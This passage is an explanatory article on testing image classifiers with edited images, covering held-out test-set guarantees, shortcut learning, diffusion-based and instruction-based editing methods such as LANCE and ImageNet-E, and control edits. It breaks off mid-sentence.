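# How vision models respond to different kinds of image edits, and what this shows about robustness beyond the held-out test set

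## What a held-out test set shows and what edited images add

Image classification means assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "golden retriever", "plate" or "dog sled". A vision model, or classifier, learns to do this from a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. Its developers then usually judge it by its accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled pictures from the same source that they kept out of training. To make an edited test set, a newer kind of test, researchers take ordinary test pictures and use an image generator or another program to change one thing in each, such as the background, the size of the object or the weather, while keeping the correct label the same. If accuracy falls, the model lacks robustness to that change.

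Much of this work starts from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. An annual competition from 2010 to 2017 used a 1,000-class subset, now called ImageNet-1k. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and gave each exactly one correct label. Researchers still use the 2012 edition, which has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers withhold the test labels, so outsiders cannot score models on those images themselves and commonly use the validation images as the test set. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), for example, reports most of its results on the validation images.

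*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) calls top-1 accuracy still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. It is the share of pictures for which the model's first choice matches the label. The competition used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the correct label is missing from the model's five best guesses. The winning entries' top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained human, according to the history in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

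Four families of models appear repeatedly in the tests. ResNet, which won the 2015 ImageNet competition, is a convolutional network. It applies small filters across the picture in many layers, with extra connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. A vision transformer (ViT) divides the picture into patches and repeatedly updates its description of each patch using all the others. ConvNeXt is a later convolutional network whose designers borrowed features from transformers. CLIP learned from pairs of pictures and captions to represent matching pictures and texts as nearby vectors, and it can classify a picture by finding the class name with the nearest vector.

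### The guarantee behind a held-out score

If a model misclassifies 9% of its 50,000 test pictures, that 9% is its empirical error. The empirical error is useful mainly as an estimate of the population error, the probability that the model misclassifies a new picture from the same source. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats this as the ordinary statistical problem of estimating a mean from a sample. The estimate relies on the assumption that the test pictures are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate random draw from the same distribution. A distribution here assigns each possible labelled picture a probability of being drawn.

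Count 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963 about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, then limits how far the average over n pictures is likely to stray from the true mean:

P( |empirical error − population error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of being wrong that the tester will accept, and solve for ε. The result is the margin of error:

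ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

*PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) derives the same expression and applies it to a fixed model and an independent sample. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With n = 50,000, the margin is √(3.69/100,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. If a model scores 91% on the sample, its accuracy on the whole population is between roughly 90.4% and 91.6%, with 95% confidence.

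Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many pictures. Dive into Deep Learning gives a figure of about 15,000 pictures for a margin of one point, but its calculation covers misleading scores in only one direction. The two-sided formula above requires about 18,400. The inequality also tends to overstate the margin because it has to hold for any error rate. For a model with 91% accuracy, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.25 points on 50,000 pictures.

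### Where the guarantee stops

The result is strong and holds for a network of any size or design, under conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. The test data must be independent of the model, the pictures must be i.i.d. draws, and there must be enough of them. ImageNet is easily large enough.

Independence is more doubtful. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) fixes the classifier before applying the inequality to the held-out pictures. Developers break that order when they use a test score to choose their next design, and researchers have been consulting the same ImageNet pictures for well over a decade. Comparing many models weakens the guarantee even without any tuning. With twenty models, each with a 5% risk of a misleading score, the inequality can no longer rule out that at least one score is misleading.

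In practice, reusing a test set seems to have done less damage than one might fear. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected a new test set by imitating the original procedure. Models did about 11 to 14% worse on it, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, but their ranking stayed the same, and the more accurate recent models lost less. Over-tuning should not have shrunk in newer models, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of pictures were collected. Their careful attempt to sample the same population again had missed it by far more than the sampling margin, and they found it "surprisingly difficult" to match the distribution of an existing dataset.

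The limit that matters most for robustness is that the guarantee covers only the distribution the test pictures came from. Usually nobody can define that distribution precisely, as *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) points out about a smaller image benchmark. For ImageNet, it is roughly the photographs that people had put on the web by about 2012, that a search engine returned for the name of a class, and whose label several paid workers agreed on. Pictures from a warehouse camera or a phone at dusk come from a different distribution. Researchers call the difference a distribution shift and the new pictures out-of-distribution (OOD). The margin of 0.6 points does not apply to these pictures.

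But the formula has no term for the training data, and its margin applies only to the population the test pictures represent. If a tester drew 50,000 independent photographs of snowy scenes, the margin would again be 0.6 points, this time for accuracy on snowy scenes. A held-out score is usually precise enough, but it doesn't measure accuracy on kinds of pictures the test set leaves out.

The guarantee is also about agreement with the labels, even when the labels are wrong. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. One picture labelled "pier", for example, shows a suspension bridge. A third of the pictures show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show no object from any class. With the new labels, the top-1 accuracy of conventionally trained models rises by up to 1.2%, which is more than the sampling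 margin. Edited test sets made from ImageNet photographs inherit some of these wrong labels.

### How an average hides a weak category

Even for the right population, a single accuracy figure can conceal a serious weakness. Sort the test pictures into categories by some condition, for instance those with heavy snow and those without. Overall accuracy is then a weighted sum:

accuracy = Σ (frequency of category × accuracy in category)

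Say that 2% of the test pictures show heavy snow and that the model gets 40% of them right, against 92% of the rest. The score is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.92, or about 91%. Now a ski resort installs the model, and 30% of its pictures show heavy snow. Accuracy becomes 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.92, about 76%. The model is the same and so is its accuracy in each category; only the frequencies moved. (The calculation supposes that snow at the resort is as hard for the model as snow in the test set, which a careful tester would want to verify.)

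A category that makes up 2% of the pictures can shift the overall score by at most two points. If the developers repaired the fault completely and brought snow up to 92%, the overall score would rise from 91% to 92%. On a leaderboard, that looks like a modest improvement, which could equally have come from slightly better results on everything else. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) criticize aggregate scores for treating all test pictures alike and not distinguishing one kind of error from another.

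One remedy is to report accuracy on the category separately. But someone first has to find its pictures, and 2% of 50,000 is only 1,000, for which Hoeffding's margin is 4.3 points. A single ImageNet class has 50 validation pictures, which gives a margin of 19 points, and perhaps one of the 50 shows snow. Test sets contain few pictures of rare conditions, and especially of rare combinations of object and condition. A tester can fill this gap by editing snow into as many pictures as the test requires. The edited images give an estimate of accuracy in a category, but not of how often the category occurs in use.

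### Shortcut learning

A model can do well on average but poorly in one category because of the evidence it learned to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The paper's simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters removed the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where stars appear but nothing useful about what they look like.

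At least three rules solve the original task: judge by shape, judge by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three score well on held-out pictures, and a larger test set would not distinguish them. It would only shrink the margin of error that Hoeffding's inequality gives for each score. To distinguish the rules, the tester must break the link between the class and one of the cues. For instance, randomising the size of the objects makes the pixel count unreliable.

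This also happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues cite a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

Prabhu and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 (a ResNet with 50 layers) an ImageNet photograph of huskies pulling a sled, and the model correctly answered "dog sled". When they used an image generator to replace the huskies with schnauzers, the model no longer gave the right answer, although the sled was still there. Its confidence also dropped when the new dogs were other popular sledding breeds. This is probably because, as they conjecture, few training photographs showed schnauzers pulling sleds. Few held-out photographs do either, so ordinary testing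 would not have revealed that the model's answer depended on the breed of dog.

Prabhu and colleagues caution, about similar single-picture examples, that one needs many pictures of a class before concluding that a model has a systematic bias. Relying on breed is also not a fault in every setting, since it does no harm where only huskies pull sleds. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and a tester who edits the breed has already decided that breed should not matter.

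### The edit categories

An edit is label-preserving if a person would still give the picture its original label afterwards. This depends on the label as well as the edit. Replacing a husky with a schnauzer leaves the label "dog sled" true, but it would make a breed label false. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 120 are dog breeds.

Research groups categorize image edits differently. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) alters the background, size, position and direction of animals. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) generates images for 23 changes, including changes in weather, lighting and style. Eight categories cover most of the edits that these two groups and Prabhu and colleagues make.

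| Edit category | What the edit changes | One concrete picture | Who uses such an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | The place or surface around the object | A golden retriever, now on a beach | Vendrow and colleagues |
| Co-occurring object | Something else in the scene | A patio with bicycles where the benches stood | Prabhu and colleagues |
| Object attribute | A property of the labelled object, such as colour or material | A seat belt with a gold buckle instead of a silver one | Prabhu and colleagues |
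| Size | How much of the frame the object fills | A dog that covers only 5% of the picture | Li and colleagues |
| Position | Where in the frame the object stands | The same small dog, moved to a random spot | Li and colleagues |
| Orientation | The angle of the object | A bird that tilts while the scene behind it stays level | Li and colleagues |
| Weather | Rain, snow, mist and the like | A dog sled in mist | Prabhu and colleagues |
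| Style | The medium of the picture | A howler monkey as a sculpture instead of a photograph | Prabhu and colleagues |

Many of these edits can also vary in strength. Li and colleagues shrink an animal to 10%, then 8%, then 5% of the picture. An edit's strength is how far it moves the picture along the edit's category, in this case size.

Papers name image edits differently, so their results can't be compared by name alone. Li and colleagues call orientation "direction". Prabhu and colleagues call style "domain" and attributes "adjective", and they split co-occurring objects into "subject" and "object" by their grammatical role in the image's caption. They also count weather as background, so their background edits include thunderstorms. The main background edit in *ImageNet-E* makes the texture behind an animal busier or plainer. A large drop for "background" in both papers may therefore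 not reflect the same weakness.

### Corruptions, adversarial perturbations and new photographs

Edited images are one of several ways to test a model beyond its held-out set, and the older ways answer somewhat different questions.

Pixel corruptions degrade the picture without changing the scene it shows. The standard collection, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and JPEG artefacts, to ordinary test images. The program performs the same operation whatever the picture shows. Corruptions are easy to apply and exactly repeatable, and they approximate the effects of a poor camera or a bad connection well. They cannot show whether a model needs huskies to recognise a sled. The distinction between corruptions and weather edits is less clear, because ImageNet-C includes synthetic fog. A program overlays this fog on the finished photograph, whereas a weather edit uses a generator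 to redraw the scene as a misty one.

An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to an image's pixels, usually invisible to people, that an attacker computes to make a particular model give a wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues describe such attacks as tests on the worst possible data for that model. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the altered pixels form no pattern that a person could describe in words or expect to see in real use. If a model instead fails when an edit replaces huskies with schnauzers, a developer can describe the failure and respond by collecting more photographs of other dogs with sleds.

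The remaining alternative is to collect new images. For ObjectNet, workers photographed mainly household objects in their own homes, following instructions that varied the background, rotation and viewpoint. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that several leading models misclassify, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes. These images have an advantage over edited ones because they contain no artifacts from a generator.

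The weakness of new photographs is that they differ from the old ones in many ways at once. Li and colleagues object that when accuracy drops on ObjectNet, one cannot easily tell whether the cause is the rotated objects or the different source of pictures. Vendrow and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched for images of plates with utensils. The plates in the search results were almost all empty, whereas the plates in ImageNet usually hold food, so a model that failed on the new pictures might have failed because the food was missing.

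A tester can run the same model on an edited image and its original, then compare the two answers. If the edit changed only what was intended, any difference between the answers is the effect of that change. Editing also produces more test images from a limited supply of photographs. Li and colleagues made 47,872 test images from 4,352 photographs, eleven from each. However, the eleven versions of a photograph are not independent draws, so a tester cannot use 47,872 as n when calculating Hoeffding's margin for the whole collection.

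## Making the edited images

Ordinary image software can cut a dog out of a photograph and paste it onto a beach, but the seams often show, and a model may fail because of the seams rather than the beach. Most recent edited test sets therefore use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, usually guided by a text description.

### From noise to a picture and back

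To train a diffusion model, a program adds noise to real pictures, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. Call the clean picture x₀. After t rounds of added noise it has become

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is pure noise and the number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the rounds go on. If ᾱ_t is 0.64, for example, the picture has a weight of 0.8 and the noise a weight of 0.6. Given the network's prediction of the noise, written ε_θ, the same formula yields an estimate of the clean picture, which Li and colleagues use in their editing method:

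x̂₀ = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ ) / √ᾱ_t

The first estimates are poor because x_t is nearly all noise at the start. The generator therefore removes only a little of the predicted noise, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeats this until no noise remains. The early steps mostly determine the layout, and the later steps mostly determine the surface detail. Several editing methods rely on this, because a change introduced in the later steps leaves the composition largely intact.

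Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-guided generator, takes these steps on a compressed code for the picture, called a latent, and decodes the latent into pixels at the end. To follow a caption closely, it predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the caption and once with an empty text, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_empty + w · (ε_caption − ε_empty)

When the guidance scale w is 1, the formula reduces to the model's ordinary prediction given the caption. A common setting is 7.5, which makes the image follow the caption much more closely.

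Editing an existing photograph, rather than generating a new image, first requires finding the noise from which the generator would have produced it. This is called inversion. It relies on DDIM sampling, which adds no new randomness during generation, so each step is a fixed calculation that can be run backwards. The backward run is only approximate because each step requires a noise prediction at a point the program has not reached yet, so the program uses the prediction from the previous point instead. The resulting errors are small, but a guidance scale of 7.5 magnifies them, so running the generator forwards again may produce a noticeably different photograph.

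Prabhu and colleagues correct this with a published technique called null-text inversion. The program first inverts the photograph with a small guidance scale and saves the latent at every step, z₀, z₁ and so on up to the noise. It then runs forwards at the full guidance scale. At each step k it adjusts the vector that represents the empty text, ∅_k, until the step lands as close as possible to the saved path:

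minimise over ∅_k:  ‖ z_{k−1} − S_{k−1}(ẑ_k, ∅_k, c) ‖²

S stands for one DDIM step, ẑ_k for the latent that the forward run has reached, and c for the caption. The network's weights and the caption stay fixed, so the caption can still be used to make the edit. Each photograph requires 50 small optimisations, one for each step.

### Changing one element of a caption

Prabhu and colleagues combined these tools in LANCE, an automatic pipeline that needs only labelled photographs as input. One of their examples comes from the ImageNet class "hockey puck". A captioning model, BLIP-2, described it as "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table". (The settings ask for at least 20 words, to draw out more detail, so the printed caption is probably abridged.)

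A language model then rewrites one of five elements of the caption: the subject, the object, the background, an adjective, or the domain (the picture's medium). For the puck, an object edit replaces the wooden table with a marble one, a background edit adds a thunderstorm, an adjective edit makes the puck rustic, and a domain edit turns the scene into a painting.

The language model is LLaMA-7B, which Prabhu and colleagues trained for this job on only about 600 examples. GPT-3.5 turbo wrote the examples from captions in another photograph collection, following a separate prompt for each element. For the training they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

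W_new = W + A · B

A has r columns and B has r rows, and here r is 8. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A and B together have 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million for a full correction. Having fewer numbers to adjust reduces the computing resources needed for training and, with so few examples, probably also reduces overfitting.

Subject edits to this photograph can make its label false. For example, LLaMA-7B proposed replacing the hockey puck with a basketball or a lacrosse ball. A filter is meant to catch such cases. It uses a language model that represents phrases of similar meaning as nearby vectors, and it discards an edit if the changed words are too close to the class name. It also discards edits that are too close to the words they replace, since these would hardly change the picture. But the filter compares only words, so it can miss edits that make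 the label false. In a photograph labelled "space bar", LANCE changed the typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar.

Changing a single word in a caption can make Stable Diffusion produce a completely different picture. Prompt-to-prompt editing prevents this by reusing part of the original computation. The network's cross-attention layers calculate a map for each word in the caption, showing how strongly it affects each region of the picture. The program generates the picture from the inverted noise twice, once with the original caption and once with the edited one. For the first 80% of the steps, it copies the maps from the original run into the edited run. The word "marble" then acts on the region where "wooden" acted, and the puck stays where it was.

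The network also has self-attention maps, which relate regions of the picture to one another and so encode much of its layout. The program copies these too, for a fraction f of the steps. If f is high, the new picture keeps the old structure but the thunderstorm may not appear, while if f is low, the storm appears but the table may move. Since no single value suits every edit, LANCE tries six, from 0.4 to 0.9.

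It selects among the results with CLIP. Call the original picture and caption x and c, and the edited ones x′ and c′. The CLIP directional similarity is the cosine of the angle between the change in the picture and the change in the caption:

cos( E_I(x′) − E_I(x), E_T(c′) − E_T(c) )

E_I and E_T are CLIP's vectors for pictures and texts. The cosine is 1 if the picture changed in exactly the direction that the new words imply, and about 0 if the two changes are unrelated. LANCE keeps images that score above 0.2, which allows an angle of up to 78 degrees. This is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always very close to 90 degrees apart. The edited picture must also match the new caption better than the old one. Prabhu and colleagues print the formula as one minus the cosine, but their algorithm keeps high scores, which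 makes sense only if the score is the cosine itself.

The pipeline produced 781 edited images from 750 photographs in 15 classes. It requires no masks and no list of attributes from the tester, so it can generate changes that nobody had thought to try. Prabhu and colleagues also built a simpler version that replaces a random word of the caption, but it can't control the category of edit. Some other groups skip inversion, regenerate the whole picture from a caption and keep the versions on which models perform worst.

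The drawbacks of LANCE come mostly from its dependence on words and on a chain of other models. A caption cannot easily specify an object that fills 5% of the frame. The generator also associates each word with other visual features. When the pipeline changed "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in a photograph labelled "miniskirt", her clothes changed along with her age, even though the label referred to the clothes. CLIP is also a problem because it helps select the images and is one of the models that Prabhu and colleagues test. A tester who mainly wants to evaluate CLIP would do better to select the images with something else.

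### Cutting the object out with a mask

For *ImageNet-E*, Li and colleagues started from masks instead of captions. A mask M has the value 1 at every pixel of the object and 0 everywhere else. With a mask, a program can treat the object and its surroundings separately, which allows it to change the background while leaving the animal almost exactly as it was. The procedure for the background runs as follows:

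1. Add noise to the photograph up to level 50, which blurs the scene without erasing it.
2. Estimate the clean picture from the noisy one, with the formula for x̂₀, and calculate which small changes to it would make it more complex.
3. Take one denoising step and push the result in that direction, with a strength λ.
4. Inside the mask, put back the original object with a matching amount of noise.
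5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone.

The second step needs a number for complexity. Li and colleagues use the Fourier transform F, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. The function A extracts the strength, or amplitude, of each pattern, and the objective adds them up:

L_c = Σ | A(F(x̂₀)) |

The total is low for a clear sky and high for dense foliage. An older texture measure counts how often pairs of grey levels occur side by side, but it has no usable gradient, so the program can't use it to work out how to change the pixels. Li and colleagues also tried counting only the fine patterns, but that mostly produced noisy backgrounds. Using all frequencies gave backgrounds with richer textures.

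A λ of 20 makes the background busier and a λ of −20 makes it plainer. A λ of 0 gives a control edit, an image that has gone through the process without an intended change. For an adversarial version, Li and colleagues replaced L_c with a classifier's error, so that the background changes to make that classifier do worse. They also made a set with backgrounds taken at random from other ImageNet pictures.

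Edits of size, position and orientation begin differently. An inpainting program, which fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings, removes the animal and leaves an empty background. The editor then computes a new location for every pixel of the animal. It writes the old location as a column (u, v, 1), with u measured across the picture and v down it, and multiplies it by one of three matrices:

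```
size              position          rotation
[ s  0  Δu ]      [ 1  0  a ]       [  cos θ   sin θ   0 ]
[ 0  s  Δv ]      [ 0  1  b ]       [ −sin θ   cos θ   0 ]
[ 0  0  1  ]      [ 0  0  1 ]       [    0       0     1 ]
```

In the size matrix, s is the scale factor, and Δu and Δv keep the centre of the animal in place. Each equals (1 − s) times the matching coordinate of the centre. Suppose a dog occupies a square from (100, 60) to (300, 260), so its centre is (200, 160). To halve its height and width, the tester sets s to 0.5, which makes Δu 100 and Δv 80. The corner at (100, 60) moves to (150, 110), the opposite corner moves to (250, 210), and the centre stays at (200, 160). The dog now covers a quarter of its former area, so if it filled 20% of the picture before, it now fills 5%.

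The rotation matrix turns points about the origin, so the origin has to be at the centre of the animal, or the animal will swing across the picture as it turns. For the position matrix, Li and colleagues draw the shift a between 0 and the width of the picture minus the width of the animal. That range keeps the animal in the frame only if it starts at the left edge. Similarly, the range for b works only if the animal starts at the top edge. They apply position edits to animals that already fill just 5% of the picture, since a large animal has little room to move.

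Pasting the transformed animal onto the empty background would leave hard edges, and the inpainting may have left traces of its own. The program therefore adds noise to the background up to level 25 and removes it step by step. After each step it combines the two parts at the same noise level:

x_{t−1} = M ⊙ x_object + (1 − M) ⊙ x_background

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the mask selects the animal inside its outline and the background outside it. Because the network processes the whole picture at every step, it can adapt the surroundings to the animal. The blended pictures were closer to real ones than pasted pictures were, with distances of 32.6 and 50.6 on a standard statistical measure for comparing collections of images. More noise at the start would allow better blending but also change more of the background, so Li and colleagues stop at 25.

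This method gives exact control over geometry and protects the labelled object better than a caption can. But every picture needs a mask, and the edits are limited to those possible with a flat cut-out, so tilting a photographed bird will never reveal its back. The bird also keeps the light and shadow of its old surroundings, because the program restores its pixels at every step. Li and colleagues restricted the set to animals, which tend to appear against less cluttered backgrounds, and found that their diffusion model produced poor images of people.

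### Sliders for edit strength

Neither method can adjust the severity of weather on a numerical scale. A caption can only specify it in words, such as "snow" or "heavy snow". *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) provides such a scale, but gives up real photographs to do so. Stable Diffusion generates all of its images, including those without snow.

The pictures Stable Diffusion generates from a class name differ from ImageNet photographs of that class, which was the first difficulty in making the edited images. Textual inversion reduces this gap by adding an invented word for the class to the generator's vocabulary. To learn the word for golden retrievers, a program adds noise to ImageNet photographs of golden retrievers and has the network predict that noise, using the invented word as the text prompt. It then adjusts the word's vector to reduce the squared error between the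 added and predicted noise, ‖ε − ε_θ‖², without changing the network. Vendrow and colleagues had used the same technique for their generated test images.

The dial is a LoRA correction to the image generator, of the same form as the correction that Prabhu and colleagues trained for their language model. For each pair of a class and a shift, Dünkel and colleagues train a separate adapter, as they call the correction. Let c be the text "golden retriever" and c₊ the text "golden retriever in heavy snow". The training changes the probabilities with which the generator produces each picture x:

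p_new(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · p(x | c₊)^η

Pictures that are likely under both texts become more likely, and the fixed number η sets how much the second text counts. In effect, the adapter learns the difference that snow makes to pictures of golden retrievers. The tester then adds it to the generator's weights θ with a scale s:

θ_new = θ + s · θ_LoRA

At s = 0 the generator is unchanged. Dünkel and colleagues raise s to 2.5 in increments of 0.5, starting from the same random noise each time, which gives six pictures of what looks like the same dog in deeper and deeper snow. They switch the adapter off for the first quarter of the generation steps, while the layout takes shape, because a strong adapter would otherwise alter the whole scene. The usual alternative is to generate one picture from "a picture of a dog" and another from "a picture of a dog in snow", but this can change the dog's pose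 and surroundings as well, even when both pictures start from the same noise.

The method used 1,400 adapters to cover 100 classes and 14 shifts (eight styles and six kinds of weather or dust). Training them took around 2,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, and generating the images took another 350. These settings produce 420,000 images, but the published set has 192,168, partly because a filter removes images that no longer show the class. Training and generation together took about 44 seconds of GPU time per published image. Adding a shift for the same 100 classes would require another 100 adapters, each taking one to two hours to train.

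The scale s has no physical unit, so s = 2 is not necessarily twice as much snow as s = 1. Each adapter is also trained separately, so s = 2 for fog and s = 2 for snow aren't equal amounts of bad weather. An adapter for snow also picks up whatever tends to accompany snow in the generator's training data. Dünkel and colleagues concede that a failure "cannot always be solely attributed to the targeted nuisance concept".

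### Rendering from 3D scenes

A renderer computes a picture from a three-dimensional model of a scene, as a video game does. It therefore offers exact control without any of these side effects. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, used a simulation platform called ThreeDWorld to place 92 models of everyday objects in a kitchen, under 27 kinds of lighting. They then varied one setting at a time and held the rest of the scene constant:

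- They turned the object about its vertical axis in steps of 15 degrees.
- They moved the camera around the object in steps of 30 degrees.
- They raised the camera from a frontal view to a view from the top in steps of 5 degrees.
- They shrank the object to a fifth of its size in steps of 0.05.
- They slid another object across the view, so that it gradually covered and uncovered the main one.

The result was about 272,000 images. Unlike a rotated cut-out, a rendered hammer shows its other side when it turns, and its shadows fall in the right places. Nobody has to check that each image still shows a hammer, because the program put the hammer there.

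The main limit is the supply of 3D models. ThreeDWorld had 99 suitable objects, but Ruiz and colleagues rejected seven for poor quality or inconsistent size, and the rest cover only 17 ImageNet classes. Dünkel and colleagues add that snow and similar weather are very hard to render. Rendered pictures also look different from photographs. Ruiz and colleagues dropped iPods and paintbrushes because vision models trained on photographs hardly ever recognised the rendered versions. A tester can partly allow for this by counting only objects that the vision model recognises in an easy view.

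### Editors that follow instructions

Since 2025, testers have had a simpler option in editors such as FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-Edit and Gemini Image, which take a picture and a written instruction and return the edited picture. The tester doesn't have to manage inversion, attention maps or masks. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) used FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image to test vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They describe such editors as better at changing only the requested part of a picture, but they did not test this against older editors.

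The wording of the instruction matters, so Ding and colleagues give every instruction four parts: what to keep, what to change, how the change should look, and what to avoid. For example, the instruction for turning a doctor's stethoscope into headphones first lists the white coat, posture, background and lighting as things to keep. It then describes the red headphones and their position on the shoulders, requires realistic shadows and matching perspective, and rules out medical tubing and logos.

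Even so, an editor may shift the whole picture slightly or change something outside the target. Ding and colleagues check each result automatically and retry once if it fails. About 20% of the failed edits pass on the retry, and Ding and colleagues discard the rest.

Whether an edit succeeds depends strongly on the kind of edit. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, asked Gemini for 936 edits and showed each result to two annotators who did not know what the edit was meant to show. The researchers kept an image only if both annotators chose the intended answer and approved the image's quality.

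| Requested change | Usable images | Share usable | Edits per usable image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 120 of 133 | 90.2% | 1.1 |
| Colour of an animal | 120 of 135 | 88.9% | 1.1 |
| Direction an object faces | 80 of 158 | 50.6% | 2.0 |
| Spatial relation of two objects | 80 of 208 | 38.5% | 2.6 |
| Number of an animal's legs | 110 of 302 | 36.4% | 2.7 |

Gemini was reliable at repainting or reshaping one thing in place, but much less reliable at moving, turning or counting things. The low figures probably understate how well it handles ordinary requests, because Wang and colleagues asked for odd scenes, such as birds with three legs or objects facing straight up. For spatial relations, they had a language model choose the arrangement that would seem most unnatural. Still, testers often edit images to get rare combinations, so many useful test images are odd in the same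 way.

Ding and colleagues report no price or running time per edit, but the last column indicates the relative effort. For example, a tester who needs 1,000 pictures with altered leg counts should plan for roughly 2,700 edits, and for people to inspect them all. Repeating a test may also be harder than with older methods, because a company can update an editor that it offers only as an online service, and the same instruction may then give a different picture. Testers who use such an editor should save the images as well as the instructions. Qwen-Image-Edit avoids this problem because anyone can download its weights and keep a fixed version.

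Instructions also give no numerical control over the strength of an edit. A tester can ask for light, moderate and heavy snow, but the three levels may not be evenly spaced, and "heavy" may produce a different amount of snow in a picture of a dog than in one of a truck.

### Matching the method to the edit

Testers can combine these methods. For example, a tester could have an instruction-based editor replace a lawn with a beach, then use a mask to restore the original dog, provided the editor has not moved it. If only one method is practical, these choices seem the most sensible, given how each method works and what Wang and colleagues found about edit success.

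| Edit category | Suitable method | Why it fits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Mask and blending | The labelled object stays almost untouched | The object keeps its old lighting |
| Co-occurring object | Instruction-based editor, or caption edits for large batches | Words can name the thing to replace | The labelled object may disappear with it |
| Object attribute | Instruction-based editor | Colour and shape edits usually succeed | Changes in the number of parts often fail |
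| Size | Mask and size matrix | The tester sets the exact share of the frame | Inpainting may leave traces of the larger object |
| Position | Mask and position matrix | The tester sets the exact location | Large objects have little room to move |
| Orientation | Rotation matrix for a tilt, rendering for a new viewpoint | Only a 3D model reliably shows the hidden sides | Few classes have good 3D models |
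| Weather | Slider if strength matters, otherwise caption edits or an instruction-based editor | The slider varies strength within one scene | Sliders use generated pictures, not photographs |
| Style | Slider or caption edits | The whole picture should change, so a mask is of little use | A strong style can make the class unrecognisable |

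## Checking that an edit changed only what was meant

Suppose a tester edits snow into 1,000 photographs and a model's accuracy falls by six points. The snow may be the cause, but in some pictures it may hide the dog so completely that the label "golden retriever" no longer applies. In others, the editor may have changed the dog's breed as well as adding snow. Every picture has also passed through a generator, which can leave artefacts that affect the model regardless of what the picture shows. The tester has to check for each of these problems separately.

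### Control edits

In a control edit, the tester puts a photograph through the editing process without requesting any change. If a model does worse on these control edits than on the original photographs, the editing process itself has reduced the model's performance.

For LANCE, Prabhu and colleagues inverted each photograph into noise and regenerated it from its own caption. ResNet-50 and ViT-B had exactly the same top-1 accuracy on these reconstructions as on the photographs, while ConvNeXt lost 0.2 points and CLIP 0.4. On a set of at most 750 photographs, 0.4 points is no more than three pictures. (Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal answers, since a model could lose ten pictures and gain ten others. It is worth comparing the answers picture by picture as well.)

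The control for *ImageNet-E* reduced accuracy more than the one for LANCE. When Li and colleagues ran their background procedure with λ at 0, accuracy fell by 0.7 points for ConvNeXt-B, 2.0 for ResNet-50, 4.9 for a CLIP model without ImageNet fine-tuning, and 6.0 for a smaller CLIP model built on a ResNet-50. The difference is probably because LANCE uses null-text inversion, which steers the generator back to the original photograph, whereas the *ImageNet-E* process generates new background detail.

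Li and colleagues call the control's effect negligible next to that of the edits. That is fair for ConvNeXt-B, but for CLIP the control accounts for 42% of the drop they measured with plainer backgrounds. To remove it, subtract the control's drop from the edit's drop:

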